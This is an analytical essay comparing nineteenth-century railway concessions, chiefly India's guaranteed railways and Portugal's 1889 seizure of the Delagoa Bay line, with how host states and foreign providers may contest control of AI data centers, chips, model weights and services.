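# What concession contracts for railways and telegraphs reveal about long-term AI infrastructure deals

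## What concessions are and what an AI infrastructure deal contains

A concession is a contract in which a state gives a company the right to build or run a public service for a fixed period. Between about 1850 and 2000, many governments used concessions to get railways, telegraphs, telephones and power plants that they could not pay for or did not know how to build. The company, called the concessionaire, was often foreign. Governments later rewrote or cancelled many of these contracts or bought the companies out, and some found after taking over a service that they still needed the company.

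Governments are now signing long-term agreements with foreign companies for AI data centers and the models that run in them. Two states have a stake in such an agreement. The host state is where the installation stands. The home state is where the company is based, and it may protect the company abroad or restrict what the company supplies. The question is which contractual and political patterns from railway and telegraph concessions predict how host states and foreign AI providers will contest control of data centers and models, and where the comparison fails.

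### From grant to handover

Modern concessions follow a fairly standard course, which Guasch (2004) describes in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, a World Bank study of more than 1,000 contracts in Latin America and the Caribbean. The state sets conditions that bidders must meet, then usually awards the contract to the company with the best offer, such as the lowest price to users or the highest fee to the treasury. The contract fixes how long the concession lasts, what the company must invest, what quality of service it owes, how prices change and who gets the assets at the end.

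The company then raises the money and builds. Raising the money is hard because in the standard form the state owns the land and the plant throughout, leaving the company only future revenue to offer lenders as security. Nearly every contract also lets the state cancel under certain conditions, and lenders charge for that risk.

Once the service is running, the company charges users regulated prices, normally set so that it can earn a fair return. When the contract ends, the assets pass to the state, including those the company paid for. This is called reversion. Guasch says contracts usually last 15 to 30 years, which should be long enough to recover the investment. But some investment is always made late in the term, so a contract may promise to compensate the company for whatever it has not yet recovered. Without that promise, a sensible company stops investing some years before the contract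 ends.

Governments have other ways to bring in a private company, and they differ mainly in who owns and who pays.

| Arrangement | Owner of the assets | Who pays for investment | Main source of the company's income | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management contract | State | State | Fee from the state | Company leaves |
| Concession | State | Company | Users | Assets revert to the state |
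| Build-operate-transfer (BOT) | Company, until handover | Company | One large buyer | Facility passes to the state |
| Private ownership | Company | Company | Users | No fixed end |

The World Bank sees a role for management contracts where companies will not invest or the government will not commit itself for long. A build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract suits a single new facility, such as a power station, while a concession typically covers a whole network. The buyer in a BOT project is often a state utility, which signs an offtake commitment, a promise to pay for a set amount of output or capacity over years. Guasch reports commitments for 80 to 90 percent of a plant's capacity. According to the World Bank's *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects*, the buyer usually owes a minimum payment whenever the plant is able to deliver, so the buyer bears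 most of the risk that nobody needs the electricity. The terms overlap, because lawyers in common-law countries call many BOT-like projects, such as toll roads, concessions.

### The clauses that matter

A company that doubts its future revenue will ask for a guarantee, the state's promise to make up the difference if the project earns less than an agreed return. If a state guarantees 5 percent on a railway that cost 100, and the railway earns only 3, the treasury pays 2. Eichengreen (1994), in *Financing infrastructure in developing countries*, found that railways in countries as different as Canada, India, Spain and the United States often needed government bond guarantees, or grants of land to use as collateral, before they could raise enough money. The need was greatest where investors knew too little about the projects to lend freely.

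The company may also want exclusivity, a promise by the state not to admit or work with a competitor. According to the World Bank, French law by default protects a concessionaire against new concessions that would damage its rights, in return for treating all users equally and keeping the service going. For a submarine telegraph cable, exclusivity could apply to the landing rights, the permission to bring the cable ashore and connect it to the national network.

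A purchase clause lets the state buy the project on set dates at a price fixed by a formula, for example after 25 years at twelve times the average annual profit of the previous three years. Because higher profits in those three years raise the price, the company gains by putting off repairs and the state gains by refusing a fare increase.

Renegotiation is a significant change to a contract that the contract's own adjustment rules did not provide for. A fare that rises with inflation under a formula in the contract does not count. Guasch gives the example of a Latin American water concession in which the winning bidder offered the government a fee several times its nearest rival's, then asked to renegotiate shortly after the award. The concession was eventually abandoned.

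Expropriation, a state's taking of foreign-owned property, can come with or without compensation. In 1971, Chile nationalized copper mines belonging to two American companies and compensated only one of them. Citing research by Theodore Moran, Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) report in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no allies in the country and got nothing.

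### Bargaining power before and after the money is spent

Chile's copper fits the obsolescing bargain, a theory that Raymond Vernon, who led Harvard's research project on multinational companies, published in the same year in *Sovereignty at Bay*. Under this theory, a foreign investor's bargaining power falls once its money is sunk in the host state. At the start, the host must offer good terms because the investor can go elsewhere. After the mine is open, the investor cannot take it away. If profits turn out higher than expected, the original terms begin to look like a giveaway, and local firms may by then have learned enough to replace the foreigner. The government then asks for more, first through higher taxes and perhaps eventually through expropriation.

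Vernon had natural resources in mind, and later tests in manufacturing gave much weaker results. He thought the idea would also apply to public utilities. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) notes his concern in the 1990s that Asian governments were opening large utility projects to foreigners, that political risk insurance was drawing in money too quickly, and that the same thing might happen to these investors.

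Economists call the underlying problem hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk investment or dependence to force better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press. The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in operating costs and $4,000 for the capital. The only other customer within reach would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can therefore go back on the deal, offer slightly more than $3,500, and expect the owner to accept, gaining almost $2,000 a day.

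A railway is more exposed than a press because its embankments can't be used to serve another customer. In an invented example, a line costs 100 to build, earns 14 a year and costs 4 a year to run, which leaves 10 a year. Over a 30-year concession the company would collect 300 after running costs on an outlay of 100, so it builds.

Now suppose the company expects the state to wait until the line is open and then take 8 of the 10 by cutting fares or raising taxes. The company would collect 2 a year, or 60 over the whole concession, and would not recover its 100, so it refuses to build. It would also refuse if it expected the state to take much less than 8. Investors who want 6 percent a year on their money need about 7.3 a year for thirty years, so they won't invest if they expect the state to take more than about 2.7.

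Once the line is built, the 100 is gone whatever the company does next. If the state takes 8, running trains still brings in 2 a year, while stopping brings in only the scrap value of the rails. So the company protests but keeps running trains, as it would for any remainder worth more than the scrap. Before building, it would have rejected anything below 7.3 a year. A government that cannot convince investors it will leave them at least that much may get no railway at all, even though both sides would have gained from one.

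Guarantees and priced purchase clauses are meant to make the government's promise believable, but they help only if somebody can enforce them. Klein and colleagues point to another restraint, the loss of future business. A government that wants the same investors to build a second line has a reason not to interfere with the first, but that reason weakens once it has all the lines it wants.

The state can also become dependent on the company. Suppose the same line carries the country's grain to port, and a year without trains would cost the country 30. Only the company has trained drivers and a supply of parts for its engines, and the state would need two years to replace them. The state now faces lock-in, meaning it cannot change supplier without heavy cost, in this case 60. The company can demand an extra 5 a year for the next ten years, 50 in all, and the state does better to pay. Seizing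 the line would not help, because the state would get the track and the engines without the parts or the skills.

The company has reason to avoid a stoppage because it too would lose, forfeiting 10 a year in profit and very likely the concession. But even an unlawful threat can work. Klein and colleagues observe that a press owner can credibly threaten to pull out the machine in breach of contract, because the publisher would suffer at once and litigation takes time. Guasch finds a milder form of the same pressure in modern concessions, where the operator knows its costs far better than the regulator does and the government would rather concede new terms than admit the project has failed.

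Vernon's theory allows for this reversal. Eden and colleagues explain that a bargain need not turn against an investor that keeps supplying new technology, products or access to export markets that the host cannot get otherwise. They cite foreign car makers in Mexico, whose bargaining position grew stronger after entry as they built ties with local firms and offered the prospect of further technology.

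### The five layers of an AI deal

It is fairly clear what the parties to a railway deal are bargaining over, but an AI deal is harder to pin down. *Sovereign AI* (2025) counts ownership of data centers, computing equipment and chip fabrication as parts of full national control, along with control over the interfaces through which other software reaches a model, and model behavior that fits national law. For a comparison with concessions, five layers are enough: land and power, the building, the chips, the model weights, and the running service with its updates. Different parties can own, stop or move each layer.

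**Land and power.** The host state, a local utility or a private landowner can own the land and power supply. A foreign company can buy or lease them where the law allows, but nobody can move them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats them as the binding constraint on AI, because computing work needs electricity, cooling and fast network connections and cannot shift freely to places without them. The host state can shut this layer down more easily than anyone else, by withdrawing a permit or cutting off the power.

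The building's halls, cooling plant and cabling are also fixed in place, and the host state can seize them, though a foreign company may operate them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024, investment stands in for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects.

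The operator's nationality matters because, under international law, two states can claim jurisdiction over the same data hall. The host state can claim it over what happens on its territory, and the home state can claim it over its own companies wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues distinguish claiming jurisdiction from having control. Whether an order from either government takes effect depends on that government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the two states.

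**The chips** can belong to a data center's owner, its tenant or the host state, and unlike the building, they can be moved. American companies design most advanced chips, so the United States has some control over where they go, which it exercises through export licences. An export licence is a home state's permission to send controlled goods or technology abroad. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers transfers within those countries, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers and users that have American headquarters or an American parent.

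The same rule also covers how chips are used after delivery. It requires a licence for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls, and its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the aim is to prevent customers from getting around shipping restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. A host state can physically keep chips that are already installed, but it cannot count on replacing them lawfully.

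**The model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. They are by far the easiest layer to move because a copy costs almost nothing. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights to itself and sells access, so a host state may have no copy to take. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and neither the developer nor its government can recall those copies afterwards.

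How much a copy is worth depends on how far it lags behind the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. This is only one kind of task, and they judge that the gap is narrowing. They conclude that states with little AI capability of their own can run models under national control but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace, because the cost of the most advanced training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) adds that weights alone may not give an organization as much control as it wants, since control over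 a model extends to every stage of its life.

The **running service** is what keeps a model available: the servers that take requests, the user accounts, the repairs and the new versions. The provider normally owns it and can serve one country from a data center in another, if delay and capacity allow. Either the provider or its home state can stop the service. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, and that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no contractual remedy. Anthropic's other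 models kept running. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after Washington relaxed the controls.

A host state can also block such a service, or cut power to any part of it that runs on its territory. It has no comparable way to make a foreign provider continue the service or to obtain the next version.

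## India's guaranteed railways, 1849–1908

British India provides one of the longest records of how the guarantee and the purchase clause worked in practice. British companies built the main railway lines there in the 1850s and 1860s, and the Indian treasury guaranteed them a return of 5 percent a year. By 1908 the state had bought out all eight of the original companies that remained, mostly on dates the contracts had set decades earlier. The case is unusual because Britain, the companies' home state, also ruled India.

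The companies dealt with two governments. The Government of India, run from Calcutta by British officials under a viceroy, supervised the railways and paid the guarantee out of Indian taxes. The government in London oversaw it and decided the terms of the contracts, at first through the East India Company and from 1858 through the Secretary of State for India, a member of the British cabinet.

### The terms of 1849

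The promoters got much better terms than they first asked for. *Railway Policy in India* (1894), a history by Horace Bell, the Indian government's consulting engineer for state railways, recounts that in 1845 they wanted a guaranteed 3 percent on £1 million for an experimental line out of Calcutta. The East India Company's directors proposed 4 percent. The British board that oversaw the directors at first objected to any guarantee, then agreed to 5 percent in 1847, but only for 25 years. The engineer Robert Stephenson and others advised the backers of a Bombay line to refuse such terms, warning that the government could control everything and finally confiscate the works. In August 1849 the first two companies, the East Indian and the Great Indian Peninsula, signed for 5 percent over 99 years. Investors were in a strong position at this stage, as Vernon's theory predicts.

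The state also gave the land free for 99 years. In return, it chose the route and could set train times, approve fares and force them down once a line paid more than 10 percent. A government director with a veto sat on each board. After 99 years the land and works would revert to the state for nothing, though it would have to pay for the rolling stock and other movable property.

Each side could also end the arrangement earlier, but the company had better terms. Once the line was complete, the company could hand it over at any time on six months' notice and get back the capital it had spent. Unless the company defaulted, the state could buy the line only at year 25 or year 50. It had to pay the average London market price of the shares over the previous three years, which included whatever profits the market expected.

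The company's exit right also nearly cancelled reversion. A company would lose its works in year 99, but it could recover its capital by giving notice shortly before then. In a despatch of August 1870, which survives in Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*, the Government of India assumed that the companies would do this.

### How the guarantee worked

The company paid its receipts into the treasury. The treasury then compared net earnings, meaning receipts minus running costs, with 5 percent of the capital:

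- If net earnings fell below 5 percent, the state paid the shortfall and booked it as a debt of the company, at 5 percent simple interest.
- If they rose above 5 percent, shareholders took half of the surplus. The other half went to the state, first for interest on the debt and then for the debt itself.
- Once the company had cleared its debt, shareholders kept the whole surplus.

This example applies the rule to a company with capital of £10 million that earns 3 percent in its first year and 7 percent in its second.

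| | Year at 3 percent | Year at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Net earnings | £300,000 | £700,000 |
| Guaranteed return | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| State pays | £200,000 | nothing |
| Surplus | none | £200,000 |
| Shareholders receive | £500,000 | £600,000 |
| State receives | nothing | £100,000 |
| Debt at the end of the year | £200,000 | £110,000 |

In the second year, £10,000 of the state's share covers interest and the other £90,000 reduces the debt. The company would need two more years at 7 percent to pay off the debt from that bad year.

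The contracts also fixed the exchange rate at 22 pence to the rupee. The railways earned rupees but shareholders received sterling, so this clause made the state bear the loss if the rupee fell. Bogart and Chaudhary (2012), in *Railways in Colonial India*, put the extra cost at about 10 percent in the 1860s and 1870s, when by their account the rupee was worth no more than 20 pence. Bell's figures suggest that the loss began later, with the rupee at 24 pence around 1860, about 22 in 1874–75, and below 17 by 1891–92.

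The companies spent almost £20,000 a mile on the early lines, against an estimate of £12,000, and traffic grew slowly. Bogart and Chaudhary report that net earnings averaged less than 0.9 percent of capital in 1860 and had reached only 3 percent by 1869. They put guarantee payments up to that year at nearly £30 million. The Government of India's despatch gives £15 million, excluding land, supervision and exchange losses. The larger figure may include interest that the railways' own earnings covered.

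In 1869 alone the guarantee cost £1.72 million, a fifth of the government's spending on public works, according to Bogart and Chaudhary (2015) in *Off the Rails*. Much of this came from overspending on construction. The average line cost £20,000 a mile and earned 3 percent on that, or £600. At the estimated cost of £12,000 a mile, the same £600 would have covered the 5 percent guarantee. This comparison is rough because cheaper lines might have carried less traffic.

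### The deal of 1869

By then the Government of India wanted to stop using guaranteed companies. Sir John Lawrence, the governor-general, proposed early in 1869 that the state build new lines itself with borrowed money, and the British government agreed that July. The Government of India also hoped to buy the existing lines as soon as the contracts allowed, starting in 1874.

London was meanwhile negotiating to give up that right without consulting Calcutta. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a minister set out the terms for the Great Indian Peninsula company in the House of Commons on July 7, 1870. The Secretary of State cancelled the company's whole debt of £3,965,067, agreed never again to book a shortfall as debt, and gave up the right to buy the line in 1874. In exchange, the company would permanently give the state half of any surplus above 5 percent, which it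 would otherwise have kept in full once the debt was repaid. The Madras company and the Bombay, Baroda and Central India company accepted the same offer. The East Indian, the most profitable company, refused.

The Government of India learned of the deal from company reports and newspapers. In a despatch in the Qatar Digital Library volume, it protested "in behalf of the taxpayers of India" and argued that the companies had given up almost nothing. They would have been entitled to the whole surplus only after clearing their debts. To do that within the contract term, the lines would have had to earn an average of more than 7 percent a year, far above what they were earning.

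The same arithmetic also makes the cancelled debt look less valuable. If the companies were never going to clear it, the state would have received half of any surplus under the old contract, as it did under the new one. The loss of the purchase right was probably more serious, and the despatch discusses it at length.

In the Qatar Digital Library volume, the officials calculated what it would cost to wait from year 25 to year 50 to buy the railways. With interest rates at 4 percent, a promise of £5 a year for the 74 years left after year 25 was worth about £118, so the state could pay up to that much for each £100 of railway stock without raising its annual bill. The stocks were trading at about £106 to £114 at the time. By year 50, the remaining 49 years of payments would be worth only about £107, while the share price would probably have gone up.

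Officials in Calcutta could not see why London had made any concession. The government's credit had never been better, the lines were nearly finished, and the companies hardly needed to raise more money. Bell could not explain it either, though he acknowledged that the later growth of Indian exports was hard to foresee and that London may have thought it worth giving up some revenue to attract British capital.

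Under the new terms, the state and the shareholders split any surplus over the guarantee each half-year, but the state alone covered any shortfall. Suppose the £10 million company is guaranteed £250,000 per half-year, and earns £350,000 in a busy half and £150,000 in a slack one. Over the year it earns exactly 5 percent. But the state receives £50,000 from the first half and pays £100,000 in the second, which the company doesn't have to repay, so the shareholders end up with 5.5 percent.

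The fixed exchange rate shifted the split further in the shareholders' favor. In 1891–92, by Bell's figures, the Great Indian Peninsula earned 5.6 million rupees more than the true cost of its guaranteed interest. The accounts valued that interest at the old exchange rate, which greatly overstated the surplus. Shareholders received 5.2 million rupees as their half of the overstated surplus, the treasury kept 0.2 million, and the rest went to staff provident funds. In the same year the Madras line fell 3.6 million rupees short, and the state paid the full shortfall.

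### The purchase clauses in use

The East Indian, which had refused the deal, was the first to face a purchase, in 1879. According to a speech in Hansard, different parts of the line had different purchase dates, so the government could not buy the whole railway on the exact terms of the contract and had to negotiate a new one.

The parties still used the three-year average share price, which came to £125 for each £100 of stock, or £32.75 million in all. The state paid shareholders with an annuity instead of cash. Each £100 of stock earned £5 12s. 6d. a year for 73 years, which covered both principal and interest. Shareholders were already guaranteed £5 a year, so the state took over a profitable railway by promising them only one-eighth more.

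The pricing rule was worse for the government when a railway was losing money. In an 1890 debate recorded in Hansard, a member of Parliament complained that the government was about to pay a premium of roughly 30 percent for the South Indian line, which had never come close to earning its guaranteed return. Investors valued the stock as much for the guarantee as for the railway. When the Indian government could borrow at about 3 percent, stock with a guaranteed 5 percent return was worth well over face value, and the purchase clause required the government to pay for the value its own guarantee had added.

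The East Indian Railway's former owners stayed on as operators. They left one-fifth of the purchase price, £6.55 million, in a new company that ran the line for the state. The company received 4 percent on that capital and one-fifth of the net profits. The government thought a company that had run the railway well and still had a stake in its profits would run it better than officials would.

The state took over the other seven companies during the next three decades. Of all eight, it bought five at the first purchase date and three at the second.

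| Railway | Year of purchase | Purchase date used | Operator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Indian | 1879 | First | Company |
| Eastern Bengal | 1884 | First | State |
| Sind, Punjab and Delhi | 1886 | First | State |
| Oudh and Rohilkhand | 1889 | First | State |
| South Indian | 1891 | First | Company |
| Great Indian Peninsula | 1900 | Second | Company |
| Bombay, Baroda and Central India | 1906 | Second | Company |
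| Madras | 1908 | Second | Company |

The three companies purchased late were the three that took the 1869 deal. The state had specific reasons for running lines itself. The Sind, Punjab and Delhi line mattered to the army, and the Oudh and Rohilkhand line had done badly under its company.

Some later purchases followed the contracts more closely. The Secretary of State told Parliament that for two of them the governor and deputy governor of the Bank of England had set the interest rate for the annuities, as the contract required (Hansard, 1900). Neither the buyer nor the seller therefore set the rate, which was one of the main terms.

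If the companies tried to raise the price by inflating their reported profits before a sale, shareholders gained little from it. *Extractive institutions* (2019), a study of Indian railway securities on the London Stock Exchange, finds no abnormal returns in the years before the purchases. It puts the average total return on the largest railway securities at 3.7 percent a year between 1880 and 1929, less than investors earned on railways in North America, Latin America or elsewhere in Asia. These figures start too late to show how well shareholders did in the first decades, when the guarantee cost the treasury most.

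### Did the guarantee weaken cost control?

In 1861 S. Laing, the finance member of the viceroy's council, argued that shareholders 5,000 miles away had no adequate reason to hold down spending, because they got their 5 percent whatever happened. The worked example supports his argument. When earnings are 3 percent, a manager who saves £10,000 in running costs adds nothing to the dividend. The saving only reduces the debt, which hardly matters to shareholders who don't expect to repay it. Shareholders also had little reason to limit construction costs, since every extra £100 of approved spending brought them another £5 a year.

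Government approval was supposed to prevent this, because the guarantee covered only spending that the state's engineers had accepted. But Bell describes military engineers who knew little about railways and hid their ignorance by asking for more information. The companies complained of obstruction and delay. They often went ahead without approval and told the government afterwards, according to a historian whom Bogart and Chaudhary quote.

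The guarantee was only one reason for the high costs. The government had chosen a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, wider than the British standard, and India's rivers required some very difficult bridges. When the government built its own secondary lines in the 1870s, it saved money partly by choosing a narrower gauge.

The reply to Laing is that nobody would have paid for the railways without a guarantee. In the early 1860s the government offered the Indian Branch Railway Company free land and 1,000 rupees a mile each year for twenty years, but no guarantee. The company raised only £200,000 of the £2 million it wanted, and in 1867 the government in London went back to a 5 percent guarantee. Lawrence, who disliked the system, conceded in 1869 that years of trying to attract capital without a guarantee had failed entirely.

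The state could instead have borrowed the money and built the lines itself. It paid an average of 4.62 percent on its loans in the 1860s, so guaranteeing 5 percent on about £80 million of railway capital cost about £300,000 a year more than borrowing directly. That is small beside the £1.72 million shortfall of 1869, most of which the state would still have borne if it had owned equally expensive and little-used lines. Bogart and Chaudhary doubt that the state could have borrowed so much on good terms in the 1850s and 1860s. Bell adds that the government would probably have diverted its own railway funds to the war during the rebellion of 1857, whereas the companies continued to provide money.

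That defense seems fairly strong for 1849 but weaker for 1869, when the state had its own engineers and would soon be able to borrow at under 4 percent. Yet officials did not manage to stop using guarantees. Famine and the Afghan War strained the budget in the late 1870s, Parliament capped borrowing for public works, and officials in London turned back to companies. The Bengal Central Railway started in 1881 with only a temporary guarantee during construction. When traffic fell short of expectations, the government gave it a new 3.5 percent guarantee in 1887 and cancelled its arrears. The Bengal and North-Western, floated in 1882 with no guarantee, succeeded after a poor start, so by then some Indian lines could raise money on their prospects.

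Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán estimate in *The Growth Contribution of Colonial Indian Railways in Comparative Perspective* that railways had added 13.8 percent to Indian GDP per person by 1912. The guarantee's share of the credit depends on how long India would have waited for railways without it. The failed attempts of the 1860s are better evidence of that than the growth figures.

### Costs after the state took over

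Economists usually struggle to compare state and private ownership because governments tend to take over companies that are already in trouble. This is much less of a problem in India, where the state bought all the original railway companies and contracts signed decades earlier largely fixed when it could buy them.

*Regulation, Ownership, and Costs* (Bogart and Chaudhary 2012) compares each railway's running costs before and after the state bought it, using data from 1874 to 1912. The comparison adjusts for traffic, wages, fuel prices, network size, and trends particular to each line. Running costs were 14 percent lower on average under state ownership. Accidents did not increase, and the companies did not let costs rise in the last years before a purchase. The savings came mainly from employing fewer people, including fewer Europeans, who were expensive to employ.

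The result does not isolate the effect of ownership. Each purchase also brought a lower guarantee, or none, and closer supervision, and any of these changes could have cut costs. The biggest savings also came 11 to 15 years after the purchase, by which time much else could have changed.

Their later study, *Off the Rails*, finds no clear change after the purchases in total factor productivity, the amount of traffic a railway carries for all its labor, fuel and capital together. The plausible range runs from 7 percent worse to 8 percent better. This can be consistent with the earlier finding because the state-owned lines used fewer workers but more capital per worker, and running costs leave out most of the cost of that capital. The purchases probably didn't harm efficiency, but the 14 percent doesn't measure how much better the state was at running railways.

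The evidence that the guarantee itself made managers careless is also weaker than Laing's argument suggests. If the guarantee had this effect, railways still drawing payments under it should have improved more after the state bought them than those already earning their 5 percent. Bogart and Chaudhary (2010), in *State Ownership, Productivity and Colonialism*, an earlier draft of the productivity study, found no such difference. But the test covered only eight companies, so it could easily have missed a difference, and it concerns operations after 1874, when most of the expensive construction was over.

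Keeping the old companies as operators made no measurable difference to running costs before 1912 either. The East Indian's operating company received about 1.7 million rupees a year as its share of profits between 1880 and 1891. Bell noted that by the 1890s its senior officers came from the government's own railway service. The state had needed the companies' skills in the 1850s, but it had been building and running lines itself since the 1870s and was now paying for skills it already had.

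### A host that did not govern itself

The 1869 deal was the opposite of what the obsolescing bargain predicts. Once the tracks were built, the Government of India wanted better terms, but the Secretary of State in London could overrule it. More than 90 percent of the shareholders were British, and the companies' boards sat in London, where they could lobby him directly. When the government pressed the southern railways to merge in the 1860s, the Madras company appealed to him and won.

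Colonial rule also makes the orderly purchases less informative than they look. Investors had little reason to fear that India would seize a railway or stop paying, since their own government controlled the treasury that owed them the money. The purchase clauses held for sixty years, but nobody who could have broken them had much reason to. Guarantees of this kind did not depend on empire, since independent Argentina promised its foreign railway companies 7 percent. But the Indian case does not show whether a sovereign host would have kept the rest of the bargain.

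The cost results also need care, because an elected government might have kept the workers whom the colonial government dismissed. Bogart and Chaudhary think state ownership did no damage partly because the colonial government did not answer to voters or unions, so it had little reason to hand out railway jobs or build unneeded stations. It also depended on the railways for moving troops and, by 1913, for 35 percent of its gross revenue.

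Indian opinion began to influence railway policy in the 1920s. Passengers resented the condition of the third-class carriages, and Indians held few of the senior posts. An official committee split evenly in 1921 on whether the state should run all the lines. The government chose to do so, took over management of the East Indian Railway in 1925, and replaced the remaining private operators as their contracts ran out.

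## Portugal's seizure of the Delagoa Bay railway, 1889–1900

Portugal, unlike the Government of India, could cancel a foreign company's contract without asking the British government. It did so in June 1889, when it took over a nearly finished railway in its colony of Mozambique from a British company whose main shareholder was American. Britain and the United States took up the investors' claims. Portugal kept the railway, but in 1900 it paid about £950,000 for a line that had cost roughly £255,000 to build.

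### Why the line mattered

The railway ran about 50 miles inland from Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), the port on Delagoa Bay, to the border of the Transvaal, a landlocked republic of Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent. Pereira (2018), in *Colonial Railways and Conflict Resolution Between Portugal and the United Kingdom*, explains why it mattered to three governments. The Transvaal wanted to export its gold through a port that Britain did not control, because the harbors further south belonged to British colonies. Britain wanted to be the dominant power in southern Africa, which would be harder if the Transvaal had its own route to the sea. Britain had tried to get the bay in the early 1870s, but in 1875 the French president, as arbitrator, awarded it to Portugal. Portugal wanted the railway to bring in traffic and strengthen its hold on territory that more powerful countries coveted.

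Most of that traffic would have to come from the Transvaal. The line stopped at the border, so it was worth little until a second company, based in Amsterdam, built the connecting line to Pretoria, the Transvaal's capital. The Transvaal therefore had a great deal of influence over a railway that lay entirely in Portuguese territory.

### Two sets of promises

Portugal had agreed in an 1875 treaty with the Transvaal to pay half the cost of the line, but the first attempt to build it failed. Edward McMurdo, an American speculator with a record of failed and bogus ventures, then offered to build it without public money. His 99-year concession of December 1883 included no subsidy or guarantee. In return, he could charge whatever fares he liked. According to a House of Lords debate in Hansard, Portugal also promised not to build or allow a competing railway from the coast to the Transvaal in a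 strip of up to 100 kilometers on each side of the line.

In India the state had paid for the railway companies' shortfalls and kept a say over fares. Portugal avoided that cost but gave up any say over fares, which were the Transvaal's main concern.

Within months of granting McMurdo the concession, Portugal made the Transvaal a promise that was hard to reconcile with it. The concession required McMurdo to form a Portuguese company, and on May 10, 1884, the government approved the company's statutes, which gave it the right to set fares. A week later, Portugal signed a memorandum with the Transvaal's representative in The Hague. Under the memorandum, if the company built too slowly, the Transvaal could have a tramway from the port to the border to carry materials for its own railway. If the two railway companies could not agree on rates for through traffic, the tramway could also carry goods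 and passengers.

Lord Castletown, who put the investors' case in the Lords in July 1889, called this a secret arrangement. He pointed out that in 1886 the Portuguese government had flatly denied that any other concession existed. But he also read out a letter of May 1885 in which the ministry mentioned the tramway to the company and assured it that the tramway could not harm the concession. So the company had probably heard of the tramway, though perhaps not of the terms.

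### The quarrel over fares

Before he started building, McMurdo tried to agree on through fares with the Transvaal, which found his proposals too high. He then offered to lease it the line for £55,500 a year, which was 6 percent of the £925,000 he expected to raise in shares and bonds. The Transvaal refused. At that rent, it would have paid the full estimated construction cost of £281,000 in about five years.

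McMurdo then set up the Delagoa Bay and East African Railway Company in London, transferred the concession to it and kept most of the shares. Construction began in 1887. According to Pereira, Portugal and the Transvaal concluded that McMurdo's fares would drive trade onto the British-controlled railways to the south, and throughout 1888 the Transvaal pressed Portugal to force the fares down or cancel the contract.

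Telegrams and dispatches read out in the Lords show that in June 1888 Portugal's foreign minister offered to make the company finish the last section and accept the fares the Transvaal wanted, and to grant the tramway if the company refused. The Transvaal's representative replied in July that if the line was unfinished or the fares unsettled by December 1, Portugal should hand over either the railway or a steam tramway.

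The company had to build as far as the border, but Portugal and the Transvaal had not agreed where the border was. According to Castletown, the company built to the border marked on a plan that a government engineer had signed. Portugal then said that the border had moved and that the company had to build about five more miles. The company would not start the extension until it knew where the line had to end. In October 1888 Portugal named a point, without calling it the border, and gave the company until June 24, 1889, to reach it. Six of those eight months fell in the rainy season, when fever was common, and early in the new year floods rose 17 feet above parts of the existing track. Work on the extension began in May, and the engineer expected to finish in September.

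Portugal cancelled the concession on June 25, the day after the deadline, and immediately took possession of the works. The contract required it to auction the line and lease it to the highest bidder, as did the cancellation decree, a member of Parliament noted in Hansard. In Pereira's view, Portugal held no auction because it feared that McMurdo would win the line back. McMurdo had died in May, so any such bid would have come from his company or his heirs. The government instead approved a contract with a Dutch company to complete the railway, according to Hansard, and soon reached a through-traffic agreement with the Transvaal.

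### Who broke the contract

Both sides were at fault. The company missed the deadline, and McMurdo had transferred the concession to London without Portugal's permission. Portugal had not said clearly where the line ended and failed to hold the required auction. Pereira also judges that Portugal's grant of the tramway violated the exclusivity it had promised.

If Castletown was right about the border, the missed deadline was a poor reason to cancel, since Portugal had set it for a stretch of track that was not in the original plan. But he was speaking for the investors, and Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, said in the same debate that Portugal disputed this account of the border and blamed the delay entirely on the company's neglect. Salisbury thought the facts known so far suggested otherwise.

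A member of the Commons put Portugal's case more fully in a question recorded in Hansard that month. He said Portugal had extended the original four-year limit several times and had even begun building the line itself. He also said the company had spent less than £300,000, owed its contractor about £40,000 and was practically bankrupt. The minister declined to comment on the details. The member's spending figure, at least, was close to what independent experts later found.

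A speech in the Portuguese parliament suggests that Portugal cared more about the fares than the deadline. On May 1, 1889, eight weeks before the seizure, a deputy said that the minister responsible for the colonies had acknowledged the company's right to set its own fares but was not worried about it, because he could coerce the company by cancelling the contract or granting the tramway. Castletown was quoting the deputy's summary of the minister's position, not the minister himself, but the summary matches the telegrams of the previous summer.

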